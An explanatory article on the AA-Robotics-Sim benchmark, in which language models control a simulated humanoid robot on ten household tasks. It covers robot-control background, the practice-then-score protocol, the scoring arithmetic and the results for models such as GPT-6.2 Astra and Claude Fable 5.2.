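# AA-Robotics-Sim: a benchmark of language models controlling a simulated humanoid robot

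## How a language model can control a robot

AA-Robotics-Sim is a benchmark that measures how well general-purpose language models can control a humanoid robot in simulation. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released version 0.1 as a research preview on 25 November 2026 and described it in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, take in text and images and write text and code. They control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks, including playing a toy piano, watering plants and loading a dishwasher.

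### The layers of robot control

Roboticists usually divide the control of a robot into layers. In the top layer, cameras and other sensors detect what is around the robot and how its body is positioned. The next layer decides what to do, for example which of two cups to pick up first. The layer below that plans a movement to do it, and the lowest layer drives the motors.

A joint is a place where the robot can bend or turn, normally with its own motor. Degrees of freedom are the independent ways the robot can move, and most robots have one for each motorised joint. An arm needs six to hold an object at any position and angle (three for position, three for rotation), so useful arms tend to have six or seven. The arm ends in a gripper, which is often just two fingers that open and close but can be more like a hand.

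A robot's motors turn its joints, so software has to convert an instruction such as "move the hand 10 cm to the left" into joint angles. Calculating the joint angles that put the hand in a desired position is called inverse kinematics. For example, imagine a simple arm seen from above, with a shoulder, an elbow and two rigid links of 30 cm each. If the upper link points straight ahead and the elbow bends 90 degrees to the left, the hand is 30 cm ahead of the shoulder and 30 cm to its left. The new target is 30 cm ahead and 40 cm to the left. By trigonometry, the shoulder has to turn about 20 degrees to the left and the elbow has to straighten from a 90-degree bend to one of about 67 degrees. There is often more than one solution (here the elbow could also bend the other way), and with seven joints in three dimensions there are usually infinitely many, so the software also has to choose one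 that keeps the elbow from hitting furniture.

The angles then go to the low-level controller, fast software that compares each joint's measured angle with its target many times a second and adjusts the motor's effort to close the gap. The software that turns "walk forward" into coordinated leg movements is also called a controller. Walking is much harder to control than an arm bolted to a table, because the arm can stop and wait, while a humanoid has to correct constantly for gravity, its own momentum and the push of the floor. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) note in *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, that even tiny errors can topple a legged robot if nothing corrects them at once.

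### Training a dedicated robot model

A robot's policy is whatever chooses its next action based on what it senses. For decades, engineers wrote a separate policy by hand for each task. There are now two main ideas for replacing that work with something more general.

The first is to train a model specifically for robots. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, engineers train a model on the recordings, and the robot can then do the task. Most models of this kind are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. They start from a model that already understands text and pictures, which is then trained further to produce a movement from a camera image and an instruction.

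These recordings are hard to get. For one early VLA, Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots and had people operate them for 17 months, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That produced more than 130,000 demonstrations, or about 20 per robot per day. The web supplied more or less ready-made text for language models, but no comparable source exists for robot movements. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026), a Berkeley doctoral thesis, cites the expense of robot data as a reason robots do not yet benefit from scale as language models have.

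A second weakness of imitation is that a small early mistake puts the robot in a situation its human demonstrators never encountered, where the model is more likely to make further mistakes. To address this, Physical Intelligence, a company founded by members of Google's team, also lets robots learn from their own attempts, including some in which a person steps in when things go wrong. This has made dedicated models much more dexterous, but a new kind of robot or an unfamiliar job can still require more data and training.

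### Giving a language model a robot

The second idea is to connect an off-the-shelf language model to a robot. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares the robot to tools these models already use, like calculators, web search and whole computers.

Two pieces of software connect a language model to the robot. The first is a coding agent harness, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model on its own only produces text. The harness runs the code in that text, returns the results and lets the model continue. Any score therefore reflects the model and harness together. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* compares results on ordinary programming across both models and agents.

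The other piece is the robot's programming interface, the list of commands it accepts. The list can be very short. XLeRobot's *LLM Agent Control*, a guide to connecting a wheeled robot to a language model, begins with three commands: move forward, turn right and turn left. At the other extreme, the interface might let the model control each motor individually.

With both in place, the work goes round in a cycle. Say the task is to shift a can 10 cm to the left.

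1. The harness fetches a picture from the robot's camera and passes it to the model, along with the task and perhaps the joint positions.
2. The model works out where the can is and how the hand should approach it.
3. It writes a few lines of code: move the hand to the can, close the fingers, read the hand's position, add 10 cm in the leftward direction, go there, open the fingers.
4. The harness runs the code. Inverse kinematics and the low-level controller turn each command into motor movements.
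5. A new picture arrives. If the can has tipped over, the model has to notice and write different code.

The last step used to be a weak point. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, published before GPT-6 Astra, describes experiments in which raw camera images made the results worse. Results improved when a separate model described the scene in words and, after each action, reported what had changed. The models also struggled without ready-made functions, because they then needed dozens of lines of code to do what a single command could do.

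Newer models seem to cope better with pictures. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. When Astra chose the movements itself from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a menu of predefined motions using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at the easier test. Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells datasets to AI developers, and the tests used only one robot in one fixed setup. But the result suggests that a simpler interface is not always better, since the menu also hides things the model could have used.

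This second route is attractive because nobody has to collect demonstrations. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that general-purpose agents were sufficient for a class of handling tasks in which planning is most of the difficulty. Isola also points out that the model runs in a data centre and is not tuned to any one machine, so in principle every robot with an internet connection could start using it after a software update. In September, Isola still judged robots controlled by language models to be far less capable than dedicated systems. By 23 November, language models held the top two places in the ranking in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), although robots remained slow.

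### Why it is slow

In each cycle, images must travel over a network, and a very large model must process them, reason and write its answer. According to Berman and colleagues, controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds, but language models delivered one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even with extended reasoning switched off. A robot that relied on the model for every correction would miss at least 200 corrections between answers and would fall.

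Code avoids part of this problem because a program can contain its own loop ("keep moving right until the apple is in view"), which runs at normal computer speed without waiting for the model. The model can also leave balance and footwork to a low-level controller and specify only where to go. Neither helps when something happens that the program doesn't handle, such as a cup sliding out of the fingers. The robot then carries on with a plan that no longer fits, or stops and waits for a new one.

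Dedicated models had a milder form of the same problem. According to Understanding AI, a robot should ideally receive about 50 new instructions a second, but the smallest version of the early Google model produced only five. Later models produce up to 50 consecutive actions at once, so the robot always has the next movement ready.

### From SayCan to GPT-6 Astra

Researchers were using language models on robots before ChatGPT was released. In April 2022, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented SayCan, a Google system for a wheeled robot with one arm. It was designed to address the problem that a language model had no information about what a particular robot could do. Asked for help with a spilled drink, the model might suggest using a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that didn't have one.

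SayCan therefore let the model choose only among skills that the robot had already learned, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table", and scored every skill by multiplying two probabilities:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step for the instruction) × P(the skill will succeed from here)

The language model rated how useful each action would be, and a separately trained model used the robot's camera to estimate the action's chance of success. Multiplying the two numbers gave the action's score. In a made-up example with no sponge in sight, "pick up the sponge" might get 0.6 for usefulness but 0.05 for chance of success, for a score of 0.03. "Find a sponge" might get 0.3 and 0.9, for a score of 0.27, so the robot would do that first, and then the system would score the actions again. Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 tasks in a real kitchen and found that including the chance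 of success nearly doubled performance.

The language model in SayCan did not control the robot's movements directly, and every new skill had to be trained separately. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) loosened that restriction by having the model write the robot's program. When told to move a Coke can a bit to the right, earlier planners would produce the step "move a bit right", which worked only if someone had already built that skill. The new system wrote code that gripped the can, read its position, added 0.1 metres and let go. It could work out without being told that "a bit" meant 10 cm. The coding-agent cycle developed directly from this approach, which appeared at a robotics conference in 2023, though the system still needed separate software to find objects in the camera image and worked examples in the prompt.

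Google meanwhile trained models specifically for robots. PaLM-E, announced in March 2023, took images as input and produced commands in English, which a smaller model on the robot translated into movement. RT-2 followed in July and controlled the robot without the smaller model. For each camera image, it output numbers for the gripper's next position, its rotation and how far to open. Understanding AI describes a test in which researchers put framed photographs of celebrities on a counter and told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so even though Swift wasn't in the robot data, because the underlying model had learned to recognize her from web data. RT-2 was the first vision-language-action model (VLA), and most of the industry followed its approach. At the time, general-purpose language models seemed suited to planning at best.

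That changed quickly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presented it as a model for using computers, writing software, science and professional work. But Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that its skill at 3D modelling made people wonder about robots. Within about a week, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, had given Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth try was impressive. Other people posted videos of it slicing cucumbers, driving a car round a car park and solving a Rubik's Cube in simulation. Williams was struck that Astra specified the exact positions the gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models had mostly given high-level instructions for another model to carry out.

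The roboticists Williams spoke to disagreed about whether one large model could do both the reasoning and the movement. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought it entirely possible. Zeyu Shen of Princeton objected that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot, which would need a small local model anyway in case the connection dropped. Demonstrations cannot settle this because people post the attempts that worked, so a benchmark has to count the failed attempts too.

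### Why test in a simulator

A physics simulator is a program that tracks the shape, mass, position and speed of every object in a virtual scene. It advances time in tiny steps. At each step, it calculates the forces, works out which objects are touching and moves everything accordingly. It can also draw what the robot's camera would see.

Mistakes cost far less in simulation than with a real robot, which can break real dishes. The program can reset a scene exactly for the next model, and it records where every object ended up, so scoring needs no human judge. Simulation can also provide more practice. A physical robot gets at most 24 hours of experience a day, but the robotics company Skild AI says in Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) that it gave its model more than 140 years of simulated football practice. Gravity keeps acting on a real robot while a slow language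 model generates its response, but researchers can pause a simulation, as Berman and colleagues did in their direct-control tests.

Simulators are weakest at modelling contact. Whether a plate stays between three fingers depends on friction, the exact shape of the surfaces and how much they give, all of which simulators only approximate. Cloth and water are even harder to simulate because they change shape continuously, and AA-Robotics-Sim has tasks with both. Real motors also lag and wear, real cameras get knocked out of alignment, and simulated images tend to look too clean. Roboticists call the combined effect of these differences the sim-to-real gap. It can raise the score of a model whose grip would slip on a real plate, or lower a model's score because a simulated towel moves unrealistically. Developers narrow the gap in various ways. One method, which appears in *Simulation and Human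 Mocap*, uses neural networks to make simulated images look real, but it doesn't correct errors in friction.

### The robot and the company

The G1 is a small humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. It is 1.32 metres tall, weighs about 35 kg and runs for about two hours on a battery. The basic version costs $13,500 before tax and shipping, which is cheap for a humanoid, but it has only 23 joints and none in the hands. The version for researchers can have 29: six in each leg, three in the waist and seven in each arm. Two three-fingered hands add seven joints each, for a total of 43. Artificial Analysis says its simulated G1 has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera, so the 29 evidently leaves out the finger joints.

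Artificial Analysis describes itself as an independent benchmarking company. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron founded it, and in 2024 it was still a side project in a Sydney basement, according to Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). It is now based in San Francisco and has tested more than 500 models. Its best-known product, the Intelligence Index, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, none of which involves a robot (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). The company released its first robotics test, on a physical arm, in October 2026, a month before the simulated humanoid benchmark.

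## How AA-Robotics-Sim tests a model

In AA-Robotics-Sim, a language model gets to practise before anything counts. Artificial Analysis describes the benchmark as the simplest experiment it has designed on language models directly controlling a humanoid. For each of the ten tasks, the procedure is:

1. The model receives a simple objective and control of the simulated G1. It works inside a coding agent harness, so it acts by writing and running code.
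2. It goes through five practice episodes back to back, each in a new scene. It can use them to learn how the environment behaves and to take notes.
3. The testers keep only the files the model wrote. These can be memory files, notes, code or skills (in coding agents, a skill is a set of instructions and scripts for one kind of job).
4. The model attempts the task in ten new scenes, and these attempts produce the score. The room, lighting, layout, props and details of the task all change. Each attempt is a fresh run that starts from a copy of the practice files.

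During a session, a language model works from a running record of its instructions, the images it received, the code it ran and the errors that came back. Each scored episode starts in a new session without that record, so what the model learned about the robot's hands during practice carries over only if the model wrote it down. Each run also starts from its own copy of the files, so a technique the model discovers in the third scored scene can't help it in the fourth.

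Each model runs 15 episodes per task, or 150 in total. The company reports 90 scored dishwasher episodes across all models, which implies nine models at ten episodes each. The release therefore covers 900 scored episodes and 450 practice episodes.

### What the model controls

The robot has to walk, look around and use both hands. It has 29 joints but none in its neck, so the head camera points wherever the torso points. The robot has to twist at the waist or take a step to see the far end of a table.

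This makes simple jobs more awkward. If the robot leans forward to look into a dishwasher, its shoulders move too, so a position the model measured earlier relative to the torso becomes wrong. The hands also tend to block the camera's view just as they touch something, when a picture would be most useful.

The camera also produces images much faster than the model can issue commands. In an example from Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, a guide to open-source robot software, a simulated G1's head camera delivers 30 images a second. At the speeds Berman and colleagues measured for language models, such a camera would produce 75 to 150 images between commands. A dedicated robot model can use much more of that stream than a language model, which must either rely on occasional images or write a program to process them.

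The difficulty also depends on which commands the model can use. In many humanoid systems, a ready-made controller handles walking and something else directs the arms. Other systems have far more built in. Leiphone's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」*, an article from September 2026, describes how a Stanford group connected GPT-6 to a G1 through a custom programming interface. Behind the interface, a spatial memory supports navigation, and visual servoing supports grasping. In visual servoing, software keeps comparing the camera image with the target and corrects the hand as it approaches, so the language model doesn't have to make those corrections.

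Both projects use the same robot and model family, but a success with Stanford's interface and a success in AA-Robotics-Sim are not necessarily equivalent, because the score reflects the language model less when ready-made software does more of the task. The practice phase makes this distinction a little less clear, since a model that starts without a good grasping function can try to write one and keep it for later.

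The settings that a harness fixes in advance could also change how a model behaves on a robot. A tight limit on turns would favour long programs that do a lot between two looks at the scene, while a tight limit on running time would favour short ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives examples of such settings for AA-Briefcase, the company's office-work test. The agent has up to 500 turns per task, a tool for running code and, if the model can handle images, a tool for viewing them. It has no internet access, and the harness cuts off any command that runs longer than 20 minutes.

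### The ten tasks

The tasks fall into four groups.

| Group | Task | Goal | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied reasoning | Toy piano | Play a given melody | The last keys pressed match the melody |
| Embodied reasoning | Chess | Play Black's mate in one | The board shows the mating position, with the hand open |
| Embodied reasoning | Abacus | Add a given number to the one on the abacus | The abacus shows the correct sum |
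| Pick and place | Box to shelf | Carry a box from the table to the shelf | The box rests on the target shelf, with the hands away |
| Pick and place | Dishwasher | Move a dish from the table to the dishwasher rack | The dish rests in the rack, with the hands away |
| Pick and place | Laundry | Move all the laundry from a chair to the washing machine | Every piece is in the drum |
| Assembly and tool use | Conveyor | Fit a part onto the cart that a conveyor brings | The part is fully seated, with the hand open |
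| Assembly and tool use | Pour-over | Pour water from a kettle through a coffee dripper into a vessel | At least 150 ml passes through the dripper, with at most 5% spilled |
| Assembly and tool use | Water plants | Water every potted plant with the kettle | Every pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled |
| Mobility | Walking | Walk to a goal | The robot reaches the goal without moving a package |

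"Embodied reasoning" means that the model has to work out an answer and then carry it out with the robot's body. Finding a mate in one, a single chess move that ends the game, is a beginner's exercise for anyone who knows where the pieces stand. The robot's version is harder because the model has to read the position from a camera image and then move one small piece without knocking over its neighbours, since a fallen piece would leave the board in the wrong position.

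Nearly all the conditions concern the final state, so a robot can often correct a mistake and still succeed. It could drop the box on the way to the shelf and pick it up again. On the piano, only the last key presses count, so a robot that hits a wrong note can restart the melody. Rhythm isn't part of the condition. Requiring the hands to be open or away prevents the robot from passing by holding a box on a shelf where it would otherwise fall off.

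In the laundry and watering tasks, one failure fails the whole episode, so a model can handle most items correctly and still have a low success rate. If each of four garments independently had an 80% chance of ending up in the drum, all four would end up there about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The dishwasher task involves only one dish, so a low success rate there would have to come from trouble handling that dish.

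The two pouring tasks differ mainly in how much spilling they allow. If the spill limit is based on all the water that leaves the kettle, a robot that gets exactly 150 ml through the dripper can spill about 8 ml. A robot that gives three plants 60 ml each can spill 45 ml, but it has to repeat the pour at every pot.

AA-Robotics-Sim has ten tasks, which is few for a humanoid benchmark. *SIMPLE* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 60 tasks in 50 indoor scenes and more than 1,000 objects. It uses two existing simulators, MuJoCo to calculate the contacts between objects and Isaac Sim to draw realistic images. Researchers can use it to train dedicated humanoid models as well as to test them. Because AA-Robotics-Sim has only ten tasks, the choice of tasks has a large influence on the overall score. Replacing the piano task with a second laundry task, for example, could noticeably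 change the same model's score.

### One task from practice to score

The following example uses the abacus task to show how the phases fit together. Its procedure, goal and success condition are real, but the numbers, mishaps and notes are invented.

The abacus in the first practice scene has ten beads on each rod and shows 47. The model has to add 38 to make 85. The robot should therefore push four beads across on the tens rod, taking it from four to eight, and two beads back on the units rod, taking it from seven to five.

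The model fetches an image, estimates where the beads are and writes code that moves a fingertip to the tens rod. The finger pushes too far and moves five beads. The next image shows nine tens, so the model pushes one back. It then moves the units and reaches 85 after several more corrections. In its notes, it records how far a bead has to travel and that the finger tends to overshoot. It also saves the coordinates of each rod.

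In the second scene, the table is lower and someone has placed the abacus at an angle. The saved coordinates no longer work, so the finger hits the frame. The model replaces them with a function that finds the corners of the abacus in the image and calculates every position from those. The third scene is dark, and the model mistakes seven beads for six. It adds a step that enlarges the image of each rod and counts again. By the fifth scene, the function works on most tries, and the folder contains a page of notes and a short program.

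When the scored episodes begin, the model opens the folder with no memory of writing its contents. This time the abacus shows 268, and the model has to add 154. It reads the notes, works out that the rods must show 422, and runs the saved function once for each rod. A final image confirms the sum, and the episode scores 100. In another scene, the last bead stops halfway, so the abacus doesn't show the right number. That episode isn't a success, but it could still earn some points for progress.

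A mistake in the notes can do more damage than a slipping finger because it can recur across scored scenes. For example, a program might mix up the tens and hundreds rods in every scored scene where the abacus has an extra rod. A model can notice the error and fix the program, but it has to repeat the fix in each run because every run starts from the original copy.

### How the score is calculated

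An episode scores 100 for full success and less for partial progress. The rest is two averages:

task score = (sum of its 10 episode scores) ÷ 10

benchmark score = (sum of the 10 task scores) ÷ 10

Each scored episode therefore adds at most one point to the final score out of 100. GPT-6.2 Astra's leading score of 71.0, for example, comes from 61 fully successful episodes and 10 points of partial credit from the other 39.

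Two models can get the same task score with different success rates. In a hypothetical example, one model succeeds in seven of ten abacus episodes and earns no points in the other three, for a score of 70. Another also scores 70 by succeeding in six, earning 40 points in each of two more, 20 in one and none in the last. Someone who wants the job done would prefer the first model, though the second might be closer to mastering the abacus. The success rate is therefore worth reading alongside the score.

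Artificial Analysis handles partial credit differently in AutomationBench-AA, its test of business software tasks. A model gets credit for the share of objectives it completes, but its score is set to zero if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. Under a similar rule, a robot might lose the credit for shelving a box if it knocked over a lamp on the way.

Every task counts equally, so a group's weight depends on how many tasks it has. Three groups have three tasks each, while mobility has only walking, which is therefore worth 10% of the benchmark score. The company's Intelligence Index instead gives each of its four categories 25%. If AA-Robotics-Sim did the same, walking would make up a quarter of the score. Every model completed every walking episode, so all the scores would be higher and closer together.

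If a model's true success rate on a task is 50% and there is no partial credit, chance will typically move its score over ten episodes by about 16 points in either direction. Averaging ten such tasks reduces this to about 5 points for the benchmark score. These figures assume that the episodes are independent, but they aren't quite, because all ten scored episodes of a task start from the same practice files.

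Suppose half of a model's practice phases produce good notes, and it succeeds in 90% of scenes with them, while the other half produce poor notes, and it succeeds in 50%. Its average success rate is 70%. If each of the ten scored episodes had its own practice phase, the task score would typically be within about 14 points of that average. With one practice phase for all ten, the typical error rises to about 24 points, because every episode uses the same notes.

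Adding scenes would not help much in this example, since the error would still be about 20 points with 100 scored scenes. Repeating the practice would work better. Five separate practice phases with two scored scenes each would bring the error down to about 16 points without adding scored episodes, but the model would need 25 practice episodes per task instead of five. The real effect could be much smaller than in this invented case, but a small gap between two models on a single task probably shouldn't be taken very seriously.

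### What practice measures

The company usually gives models clear instructions without worked examples, and in most of its tests an answer has to be right on the first attempt. Even in AA-Briefcase, where tasks build on one another over several weeks of a simulated project, the model does each task in an independent run, without its own earlier work. For later weeks it may instead receive the same standard files as every other model, so a poor start doesn't hurt its later work. In AA-Robotics-Sim, by contrast, each model has to continue from whatever it produced earlier.

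Five practice episodes give the model a chance to learn how the robot's body behaves. A language model may know a lot about kitchens, but it cannot know from its training how far this particular hand opens or how much the body sways when an arm reaches out. A failure on the first attempt might only mean that the model hadn't yet learned such things, so a failure after practice is better evidence of its ability.

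Practice also tests skills that have little to do with moving a robot. The model has to decide what to try when nothing is at stake, guess which lessons will still hold in a different room, and write them down clearly enough for a reader who wasn't there. A model that handles objects well but takes bad notes will lose points, so the score partly measures how well a model prepares itself.

The layout changes in AA-Robotics-Sim, so notes of exact coordinates are nearly useless. Whether this is realistic depends on the use. A robot in one family's kitchen would use the same dishwasher every day, and exact coordinates would be among the most useful things it could save. The test is closer to the situation of a company that wants to develop one set of files for robots in a thousand different homes.

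Training a dedicated robot model on demonstrations stores what it learns in millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read. In AA-Robotics-Sim, what the model learned is in a folder, so a person could open it, find a line that confuses two rods of the abacus and correct it.

A scored episode alone isn't enough to tell how much the folder helped. The model might have done just as well without it, or wasted time on bad advice. Measuring the folder's effect would require running the same scenes with an empty folder and comparing the results. Comparing scored episodes with the model's own practice episodes takes less work but is less reliable, because the scenes differ and the model is still experimenting during practice.

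### What a research preview promises

AA-Robotics-Sim is at version 0.1, and Artificial Analysis calls it a research preview that it plans to expand. The company could still add tasks, change the success conditions or give the models different commands. It makes firmer promises about its established language-model tests, where it commits to testing all models under identical conditions and disclosing its prompts, scoring criteria and limitations.

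The October test on a physical arm was also a preview. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, the catalogue of the company's regular tests, still did not include it on 24 November, the day before the humanoid benchmark came out. A model's result with the G1 does not affect its place in the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index.

Even established tests change. Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase changed how ratings are calculated, which shifted the scores but mostly kept the models in the same order. The catalogue labels many older tests "legacy" and marks the science programming test SciCode as under review. AA-Robotics-Sim is at version 0.1 and is likely to change more than these. If the next version has twenty tasks or an easier way to grasp a plate, a model that scores 80 on it will not necessarily be better than one that scored 71 on version 0.1.

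## What the models achieved in AA-Robotics-Sim

GPT-6.2 Astra came first in AA-Robotics-Sim with 71.0 out of 100, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 followed with 57.5, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 53.7. Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored episodes after five rounds of practice on every task. Fable completed 43 and Sol 41.

The other six models scored lower than Sol. One was evidently GPT-6.1 Sol, the previous version of Sol, since it performs most of the tasks in the company's example videos. Every model scored at least 10, because they all completed every walking episode and walking is worth 10 points. On the other nine tasks, Astra averaged 67.8, Fable 52.8 and Sol 48.6.

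Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places Astra second in the company's general ranking, behind Fable. The humanoid results instead follow the same order as AA-3D, another of the company's tests, in which people rate the interactive 3D scenes that models build. Astra has 1318 points on AA-3D, Fable 1271 and Sol 1259. The two tests may be related, because placing a chair correctly in a virtual room takes much of the same geometry as placing a robot's hand, but two unrelated tests would also rank three models in the same order one time in six. The order was different again in the company's October test with a physical arm, where Astra scored 79, Sol 78 and Fable 75.

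Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge, and it completed two-thirds as many episodes. The difference in cost per episode could be larger or smaller, because a model that struggles with a task may write much more before it finishes or gives up.

### How much partial credit matters

Astra received partial credit of about 26 points, on average, for each of the 39 episodes it didn't finish. Its average score of 71.0 over 100 episodes amounts to 7,100 points. The 61 completed episodes account for 6,100 of those, which leaves 1,000 for the unfinished ones. The table gives the same calculation for all three models.

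| Model | Score | Completed episodes | Unfinished episodes | Points from partial credit | Average per unfinished episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 | 39 | 1,000 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 | 57 | 1,450 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 | 59 | 1,270 | 22 |

An average of 26 could mean that Astra earned about a quarter of the points in nearly every unfinished episode, or that it came very close to finishing a dozen of them and earned almost nothing in the rest. The second case would give much more reason to hope that the next model will complete some of those episodes.

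Astra's published lead of 13.5 points over Fable comes entirely from finishing more tasks. Astra completed 18 more episodes, which is worth 18 points on the benchmark score. Fable earned 4.5 more points than Astra in partial credit, but only because it had more unfinished episodes in which to earn it.

Fable's lead over Sol is less solid. Of the 3.8 points between them, 2.0 come from two extra completed episodes and 1.8 from partial credit, so nearly half the gap depends on how Artificial Analysis values incomplete work. Stricter rules for partial credit wouldn't change the order, though. With half as much partial credit, the scores would have been 66.0, 50.3 and 47.4. With none, they would have been 61, 43 and 41.

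### From walking to laundry

Walking is the only task that every model completed in every episode. Each of the nine models ran ten episodes, and in all 90 the robot reached the goal without moving a package.

The models probably did little to keep the robot upright. Language models respond far too slowly to balance a legged robot, as Anthropic's experiments showed, so fast software must have handled the footwork. It is very unlikely that nine different models each wrote a working walking controller during five practice episodes, so the software was almost certainly there from the start. The models still had to find the goal, choose a route and leave enough room for the robot's body when passing the packages. These skills matter, since a robot that kicked things over would be useless in a warehouse, but they are closer to navigation than to what most people mean by controlling a humanoid.

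Robots' legged movement in general is more advanced than their household work. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the roboticist Wai-keung Fung reports that a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at a robot competition in Beijing. Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58 seconds. Fung says running is physically difficult but a clear task, since the route is known and the track is predictable.

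On the toy piano, most models played the full melody in most episodes, and Astra did so in all ten. The task suits a model that works by writing code because the keys are rigid and stay in a row, so a program that has located two of them can calculate where the others are. The robot also doesn't have to pick anything up.

Astra also got the abacus right in all ten attempts. The beads slide along fixed rods, so a slightly misplaced push still moves a bead in the right direction, and the model can look at the result and correct it. Small errors matter less with beads and piano keys than they would with a stack of plates.

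The conveyor task, the third besides walking that Astra completed perfectly, is more impressive. The robot has to hold a part, line it up with a cart and seat it fully. Roboticists would call this contact-rich manipulation because the outcome depends on forces and friction between the hand, the part and the cart. A slightly tilted part can jam halfway in, and pushing harder may make the jam worse.

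Astra's ten out of ten on the conveyor is also the result most likely to change on a real robot. O'Shei (2026) warns in *RoboDojo brings bimanual tasks to Isaac Lab* that a policy that works cleanly in simulation can jam or drop parts on real hardware, especially when the parts fit tightly. The score shows that Astra can see where the part belongs and bring it there at the right angle, but it is much less certain how Astra would cope with a part that sticks.

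Astra completed 61 episodes, 40 of them in walking and the three other tasks where it had a perfect score. No model completed the laundry, so the other 21 must come from chess, the box, the pour-over coffee, the plants and the dishwasher. Only five dishes reached the rack across all the models, so Astra completed at most five dishwasher episodes. It therefore completed between 16 and 21 of the 40 episodes in the other four tasks, or about 40% to 53%. Its success rates on those four could differ widely. For example, the box could have nearly always reached the shelf while the chess piece rarely reached its square.

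Leaving out walking and laundry gives a fairer comparison of the models, because all three completed the same number of episodes on each of those tasks. On the other eight tasks, Astra completed 51 of 80 episodes (64%), Fable 33 (41%) and Sol 31 (39%).

The models did much worse at loading the dishwasher. In 90 episodes, only five dishes ended up in the rack, or one for every 18 episodes. Artificial Analysis concludes that no model loaded the dishwasher reliably. Even if a single model had placed all five dishes, it would still have failed in half of its episodes.

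The models did even worse on the laundry task. None finished with any item in the washing machine, so the rule that every piece has to be in the drum made no difference. If each scene had at least two pieces of laundry, the nine models had at least 180 pieces to load in total. If each piece is treated as a separate try, loading none of them would be unlikely unless the chance of success per piece was below about 2%.

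These two tasks also account for 15 to 20 of the 39 episodes Astra didn't complete. It completed none of its ten laundry episodes and left at least five of its dishwasher episodes unfinished.

### Why cloth is difficult

The number of garments in the drum doesn't show what went wrong on the way there. But robotics researchers have long found cloth difficult to handle, for reasons that fit this task well.

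A box keeps its shape, so six numbers are enough to describe its position and angle, and a program can use them to calculate where the fingers should go. Even a rough model of a towel, as a grid of ten by ten points, needs 300 numbers, and the camera can't see most of those points when the towel is crumpled. This makes it hard to predict what the fingers will catch with the usual method of finding an object, moving the hand to its coordinates, and closing the fingers.

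The towel also changes shape as soon as the robot touches it. In Fung's example, picking up a T-shirt by one corner makes the rest of it move. Lifting one item can also drag another along, such as when a sleeve is hidden under another garment or trousers are twisted around a towel. A plan made from an image taken before the grasp is then out of date, and a language model needs several seconds to make a new one.

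People rely on touch for much of this. Fung says that a person feels the fabric slip and adjusts their grip almost automatically, and that some robots have sensitive fingers while others depend mainly on cameras. A robot that depends on a head camera has to see a sock slipping, and its own hand may block the view.

The benchmark's version of laundry leaves out most of what Fung finds hard about the chore. The robot doesn't have to sort, fold or iron, and the clothes can land in the drum in any shape. This makes it more surprising that none of the 180 garments made it in. The robot has to grip a garment, lift it clear of the chair, carry it to the machine, get it through the opening and pull its hand back without dragging the cloth out again. If each of these five steps worked half the time, about 3% of the garments (0.5⁵), or five or six, would make it. Since none did, at least one step probably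 failed almost every time, rather than all five failing moderately often.

Tests on a real robot suggest that handling cloth is not in itself beyond these models. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports on Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models control a two-armed robot. Before GPT-6.2 Astra, models had failed all 143 valid attempts to unfold a T-shirt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, and also tied a knot in a rope, which no AI had done in that test before. Its average success rate over the 16 tasks was 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier.

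The same model unfolded a real T-shirt in one test and couldn't get a simulated garment into a drum in another. Several differences might explain this. XDOF's robot works at a fixed station and doesn't have to balance, and unfolding a shirt on a table doesn't involve carrying it. The hands and the available commands are different too, and the simulated cloth may be harder to hold than real cloth. To help find out, an experienced operator could control the simulated G1 remotely and try to load the same washing machine. If the operator also failed, the score of zero would mostly reflect the simulated hands and fabric. If the operator succeeded, the problem would lie with the models or the commands they had.

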